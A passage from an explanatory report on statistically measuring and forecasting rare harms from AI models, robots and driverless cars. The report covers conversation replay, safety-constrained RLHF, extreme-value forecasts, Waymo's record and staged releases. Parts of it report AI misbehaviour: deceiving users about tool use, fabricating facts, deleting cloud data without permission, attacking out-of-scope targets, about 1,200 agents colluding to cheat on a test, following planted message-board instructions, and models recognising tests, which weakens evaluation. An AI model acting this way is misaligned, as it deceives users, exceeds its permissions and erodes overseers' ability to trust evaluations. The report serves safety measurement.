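| Assistance with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay beat the no-change guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the no-change guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much, and in those categories the no-change guess is by definition wrong by at least that factor.

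Replay was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 large changes, replay got the direction right 12 times and the existing test 7 times.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, and a forecast that is too low makes the model look safer than it is.

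To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because these histories matched real use, the remaining errors came mainly from differences between the test system and the live product. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without the differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The old model's earlier replies therefore seem to have mattered fairly little in this case. Simulating several turns also didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in many categories, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay would work after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

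Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, improved the method after the release, and registered a second set before looking at the outcomes. Their forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations.

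Outsiders can use replay too, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

OpenAI has since used replay in its safety reports. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations reproduced its actual rates with a median error of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since publishing them.

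### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent may run code, edit files and send messages, so its next situation depends on systems outside the conversation. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. To make the simulation realistic, they gave that model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

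A judge model then tried to tell the real record from the simulated one in each pair. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, which is about what guessing would give. The test used only one judge, and another judge or the agent itself might detect a difference that this one missed.

OpenAI replayed the last turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. It flagged nothing at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, this gives an upper bound of about 0.006% on the rate of such flags, but only for single turns on similar tasks with simulated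 tools, and only for behaviour that the monitor can detect.

### Training with a held-out safety test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's choices between two responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian safety test to this training. They first use the choices to fit a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness.

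They then split the prompts into two sets. On the first set, they train a candidate to earn high rewards while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit τ. The candidate then answers the prompts in the second set, and the cost model scores its answers. The algorithm returns the candidate only if

$$\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\;\le\;\tau,$$

where C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m costs and t is a value from Student's t distribution. The candidate writes its own answers, so the test needs no importance weights.

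The proof assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Using Hoeffding's inequality removes the need for the bell-curve assumption if the costs have known upper and lower limits.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small model, 1,000 training examples per trial and a permitted error rate of δ = 10%. The algorithm never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. If the trials were independent, this rules out error rates above about 9.5%, just below δ. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. In a separate comparison at five cost limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the test, exceeded the two strictest. Each method had only one run per limit.

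The guarantee limits the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. People's choices show only which of two responses to a prompt is more harmful. Adding the same number to every cost would fit those choices equally well, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out.

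Rare harms can also have little effect on the average. If 99.9% of responses have a cost of −5 and the rest have a cost of +20, the average is −4.975, well below a limit of zero.

Holding out prompts doesn't protect against mistakes in the cost model. Training pushes the candidate towards responses the cost model scores as harmless, including any it scores wrongly, and the same cost model then scores the held-out answers. Fresh human labels on those answers would avoid this. The medical question-answering test in Conformal policy control had reference answers to check against, which most conversations lack.

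Chittepu and colleagues also made several comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge instead of the cost model. In one, GPT-4 compared the harmfulness of responses to 100 new prompts. It rated their model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 46 prompts and more harmful for 29. This is evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't measure how often their model's responses are harmful.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

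A test in which all 1,000 responses are harmless rules out only harm rates above 0.3%, but a popular model may answer billions of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show a given behaviour. A prompt that has produced only harmless responses so far may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one.

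Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for large n

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)=c+k\ln n.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then extend the fitted line to larger n.

For example, suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in n. Q would then be about one in 460 for one prompt in 10,000, and about one in 60 for one in 100,000.

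They tested this on prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, not just the riskiest ones, forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

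Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test counted any response with a relevant keyword, and its forecasts were also accurate.

These forecasts have no error probability δ, so they aren't guarantees. They depend heavily on ten prompts and assume the line continues beyond the data. They also assume future prompts come from the same source, but attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail.

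*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses the risk of individual prompts to forecast the worst risk among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If no test prompt exceeds τ, the observed F(τ) is 1 and the forecast chance is zero for every n, unless the analyst extrapolates as Jones and colleagues do. The paper's test used 30% of 7,725 prompts to forecast the other 70%, a set only about 2.3 times as large.

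Developers can also use importance sampling to measure rare harms at lower cost, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response one time in a million, and a modified version gives it one time in ten. A developer can sample from the modified version and give each harmful response a weight of 0.00001. About 1,000 samples would then estimate the original probability to within roughly 10%. This works only for harmful responses that the modified version produces often enough.

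### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it will in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

A model recognizing that it is being tested is another case of a changed state distribution. The state includes every clue in the prompt and the surrounding system, and tests may contain clues that real use doesn't. Running more tests doesn't remove this difference, because the same policy is still applied to different states in real use.

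In ordinary chat, replaying conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests.

Replay worked less well with Astra's coding tasks. Written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of Astra's replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records. OpenAI cautions that these figures aren't directly comparable because several models produced the original records. After excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

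The replay doesn't show what Astra would have done in those 9.6% of tasks if it hadn't noticed the test. In the worst case, it would have misbehaved seriously in all of them. So although the measured rate of serious misbehaviour was 0.06%, the true rate could be as high as about 9.7% without a further assumption.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use.

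Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned.

### When agents interact

METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes worked together to cheat on a test (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Logs of agents working alone would contain no examples of such cooperation.

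When agents exchange messages, each agent's state depends on the other agents' policies. If a company replaces the model behind all of them, it changes both how each agent acts and which situations it encounters. KL divergences add up across agents, so if each of 1,200 agents is 5 nats from the old model, the group is 6,000 nats away, which is too far for reweighting the old logs to work.

Direct tests also become less informative when agents can communicate. If 1,200 agents work independently and none causes harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the harm rate, with 95% confidence. If they can all communicate, the 1,200 runs may amount to a single trial of the group, and one harmless trial rules out only harm rates above 95% at the same confidence level.

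OpenAI tested Astra with a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, such as disclosing private information. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions, while Sol engaged in 84% and followed them in 52%. The instructions were already on the board when each run began, so this test doesn't show what happens when agents influence each other over time. OpenAI also says none of its measurements covered communication between agents working for the same user, which it had seen in internal testing.

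## How much direct testing is needed where the logs run out?

By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 3 million episodes without harm to show with 95% confidence that a policy does harm in fewer than one in a million episodes. The developer can shorten the test only by adding an assumption, such as that the new version is no worse than the old one, or by testing mainly in the situations most likely to cause harm.

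A policy's true harm rate has to be well below the tolerance for the policy to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is half the tolerance, the policy has a 22% chance of completing the 3 million episodes without harm. If it is a tenth of the tolerance, the chance is 74%.

The test itself can also cause harm. Testing for any tolerance α takes about 3/α episodes, so a policy with a harm rate of exactly α would cause about three harms on average if it ran for all of them.

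### Hundreds of millions of miles

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

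A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years, so Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the 400-year figure silly. But a fleet of that size is a commercial release, and if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die before the measurement was complete.

Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026).

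These results are strong because injury crashes are common. At the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, fewer than a million miles without one would show an improvement. Waymo's figures also imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact calculation from these counts puts the average rate below 0.03 per million miles with 95% confidence, about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo doesn't count deaths separately in its comparison, so the comparison can't answer the question that Kalra and Paddock asked.

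### Which policy drove the miles?

Those miles come from more than one policy. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the record. The 95% limit applies to an average over every version so far, weighted by miles driven.

Suppose the newest version has driven 5 million miles without a serious crash. Its own record rules out only rates above 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.21. It would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is better than human drivers on this measure, and by then the company may have replaced it.

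Waymo describes its crash record as retrospective. The company decides whether a particular software release is safe enough through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The crash record is a check on whether that process has worked in the past.

### What an average rate leaves out

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite those corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid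 "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo later recalled its robotaxis over the problem (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

All of this is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they are not counted as injury crashes. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo did not begin carrying passengers in California until November 2025. Even on surface streets, the reduction varies widely by city and crash type. Injury crashes were 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were 48% below it.

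Rare situations hardly affect an average. If one mile in 10,000 runs past a closure, and those miles are 100 times as dangerous as the rest, they raise the overall crash rate by only 1%. To see them, an analyst has to split the harm rate by situation:

$$R(\pi)=\sum_k d_k\,r_k,$$

where d_k is the share of episodes in which situation k arises and r_k is the share of those that end in harm.

This split can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the car meets a closure on one trip in 10,000, and the developer wants closures to cause harm in fewer than one trip in a million. The car must then cause harm at fewer than 1% of closures, and showing this takes about 300 closures without harm. Meeting that many would take about 3 million ordinary trips, but a test team could stage them on a track, or use real ones with a specialist behind the wheel. The staged closures have to resemble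 real ones, and the method covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

### When only a few trials are possible

Robot trials are often slow, and someone may have to reset the scene by hand after each one. Twenty trials without harm rule out only harm rates above 14%, and 50 rule out only those above 6%. A small test can therefore reveal that a policy often causes harm, but it can't certify that harm is rare.

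An alternative is to let the robot decline to act. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) studies this approach, called *calibrated abstention*, for robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A second model scores how unsafe each proposed action looks, and the robot acts only if the score is below a threshold set using past decisions with known outcomes. With n such decisions, the lowest risk the method can certify is 1/(n+1), or about 2% for 50 decisions.

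That looks better than 6%, but it holds only on average over calibration sets, which is weaker than a 95% guarantee. The paper describes its limit as the risk that an action the robot carries out is unsafe, but the threshold formula counts unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot declined to act. If the robot acts half the time, a 2% limit allows up to 4% of its actions to be unsafe.

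### Starting from a prior belief

Before a car goes on the road, engineers run simulations, check its emergency systems and test it on closed tracks. Bayesian inference can use this evidence to set a starting probability for each possible harm rate, then update those probabilities as road test results come in. This gives a probability that this particular policy is safe, which the guarantee used so far doesn't provide. But few people could justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on them when a test records no failures.

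Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the death rate is at most some engineering target ε. The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. After n clean miles, that one puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p that the assessor wants to prove. The probability that the rate is below p is then at least about

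$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of that rate. The table shows how many miles without a death are needed to reach 95% confidence. They report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
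|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to the method. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test, so the safety claim rests on that prior confidence rather than on road testing. Lorenzo Strigini, one of the method's developers, accepts that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence that people can justify beforehand. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on how often similar systems, developed and checked in similar ways, turned out to be sound. Learned policies have a short track record, so Zhao and colleagues rely partly on simpler safety systems that can stop the car and be verified by conventional methods.

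*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where confidence in safety was badly wrong. Even a modest doubt can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of an accident is one in 10 million, but thinks it could otherwise be one in 100. The average chance is then about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the figure the assessor believes is probably right.

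### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Zhao and colleagues also ask how far a new version must drive when the old one has driven 69 million clean miles. The assessor adds a second belief, held with confidence φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

If φ is 100%, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million clean miles. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

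The last figure seems odd because the assessor has more evidence than before, but the 90% prior belief was about the old version, and for the new one the assessor has only the comparison. In the least favourable case, all of the 20% doubt is assigned to the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is only slightly too dangerous. Clean miles by the old version make this possibility relatively more likely, so beyond a certain point a longer clean record for the old version increases the testing the new one needs.

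The same question arises when operating conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. If we are 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter scenarios eventually makes almost no difference.

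The closures show why a φ close to 100% needs good evidence. Waymo presumably expected its post-May corrections to make its cars safer on freeways, but they still entered closed lanes in November. A version can also be safer on average but worse in one situation, so an assessor may need a separate φ for each serious hazard.

### Releasing a policy in stages

A company can limit harm during testing by starting small and expanding as clean episodes accumulate. The betting test described earlier stays valid even if the company checks the results every day. It is simpler here because the new policy produces its own episodes, which need no importance weights.

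Suppose the company is testing a new policy for delivery robots and wants to rule out harm rates of α or more. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is a tenth of α. Each clean trip multiplies the gambler's money by (1−α/10)/(1−α), and each harmful trip divides it by 10. If the money reaches $20, the company can rule out rates of α or more, with at most a 5% chance of error.

For α = 0.1%, the money reaches $20 after about 3,330 clean trips, compared with about 3,000 for a fixed-length test that allows no harm. The fixed-length test fails if a harm occurs, but here the company can continue, and each harm adds about 2,560 clean trips to the test.

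The table gives a possible schedule. The company moves to the next stage only after proving the limit for the current one, and all trips count from the start.

| Stage | Trips per day | Harm rate to rule out | Clean trips needed in total | Days in stage | Average harms in that many trips, true rate 0.001% | Average harms in that many trips, true rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1% | 330 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
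| 2 | 500 | 0.1% | 3,330 | 6 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.01% | 33,300 | 6 | 0.3 | 33 |

A policy with a true harm rate of 0.1% would probably pass the first stage, but it has at most a 5% chance of ever passing the second. The chance of any wrong approval across the whole schedule is also at most 5%, because a policy has to pass the first stage whose limit it doesn't meet before it can reach a later one.

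The company should also decide in advance how many harms will end the release, for example three. This limit needs no statistical correction, since stopping early can't cause a wrong approval. Small stages also reduce the harm done before the company can react. If a problem takes a day to discover, a policy that causes harm on 0.1% of trips will cause an average of 0.05 harms in that time at 50 trips a day, but five at 5,000.

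The calculation requires the policy and the mix of trips to stay the same throughout. If the first stage uses only quiet streets, its trips provide little evidence about busy ones. If the company updates the policy halfway, it has to start again or justify a value of φ.

A prior belief can speed up the early stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much longer a fleet can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, rather than trying to prove a low accident rate at the start. Given 80% prior confidence that the vehicles have practically no dangerous design faults, a fleet that has run for any period without an accident can run for another three times that period with 90% confidence that no accident will happen.

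In one example, one test vehicle runs for a month, then three vehicles run for a month, then nine. After these 13 clean vehicle-months, the nine vehicles can run for another 4.3 months, or for less time if the fleet keeps growing. With a higher prior confidence of 92%, each clean year supports, at 95% confidence, five more years of operation for a fleet of constant size and about a year and a half for one that grows at a steady rate.

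### Keeping logs that can answer the next question

Better logs can reduce the direct testing that later policies need. A company has to record action probabilities and decide how much to randomise, and a little randomisation can be enough.

Suppose an alternative action might do harm in up to 1% of uses, and the company tries it in one decision in 1,000. The trial adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the harm rate per decision. After 300,000 decisions, the logs contain about 300 uses of the action, and if none did harm, the company can rule out a harm rate above 1% for that action. When episodes are long, randomising only once per episode helps, as in the insulin experiment.

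In Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, the question is which action probabilities give the most accurate estimate of a new policy's average reward. They study one-decision problems such as choosing what a streaming service recommends. If the company knows nothing about the future policy or the rewards, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case. If it knows both, the best logging policy is

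$$b^*(a|x)\;\propto\;\pi(a|x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)},$$

where x describes the user and μ(a,x) is the chance that action a succeeds. The first factor concentrates the data on actions that the new policy will take. The second favours actions with high success rates, whose outcomes contribute more to the variance of the weighted estimate.

The gain can be large. One simulation had 10,000 possible recommendations, and the new policy used only the best 10. Logging the 10 that looked best on rough estimates gave the same accuracy with 1,000 records as uniform logging did with 100,000. If the company is considering several policies, Douglas and colleagues advise spreading the data across all of them.

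If μ is the chance of harm, the formula's most informative logging policy takes dangerous actions more often than the new policy would. Suppose the new policy gives each of two doses half the time, and they harm 4% and 1% of patients. Under the formula, two-thirds of patients would get the more dangerous dose. This reduces the variance of the estimate by about 10% but raises the harm rate during logging from 2.5% to 3%. A company that measures harm should therefore put a safety limit on the logging policy first and optimise within it. Douglas and colleagues also minimise average error, which doesn't by itself give a bound with a known error probability.

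The logs also need enough detail about failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a driverless car's plan. It can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish between them. They show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Ideally, each record would include the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. The version matters most for applying evidence to later policies, because without it nobody can tell which policy was driving during the failure-free miles.

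### Rules for updates

Regulators often ask whether a changed system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find versions of this principle in rail transport, medical devices and industrial safety standards. They point out that the rules don't specify how much the old system's record should count, so assessors tend to accept all of it or none.

Some regulators don't require statistical proof of very low failure rates. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this statistically would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators instead accept evidence that the software's developers followed good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks that include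 statistical testing, usually for systems with less extreme targets.

Under UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars, the developer keeps updating the safety case from experience on the road. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) argues that the measure of safety should stay fixed while the system changes. In its example, a safety function switches off a learned perception system when the vehicle strays too far from its intended position. If engineers later allow a larger deviation, they should still count failures against the original limit. Otherwise the record could improve simply because the definition of failure had loosened.

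California's freeway restriction stays in force until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. More miles without incident on city streets wouldn't provide that evidence.

Medical devices have the most explicit arrangement for updates. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their risks. It can then release updates that stay within the plan without a new application.

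Such a plan sets the test before the update exists, so the manufacturer can't choose a test that happens to favour the new version. Repeated testing is still a problem, since a manufacturer that updates a device every three months will make 20 attempts in five years. The plan can address this by setting a smaller error probability for each successive update. It can also state how many harms will cause the device to be restored to its previous version.
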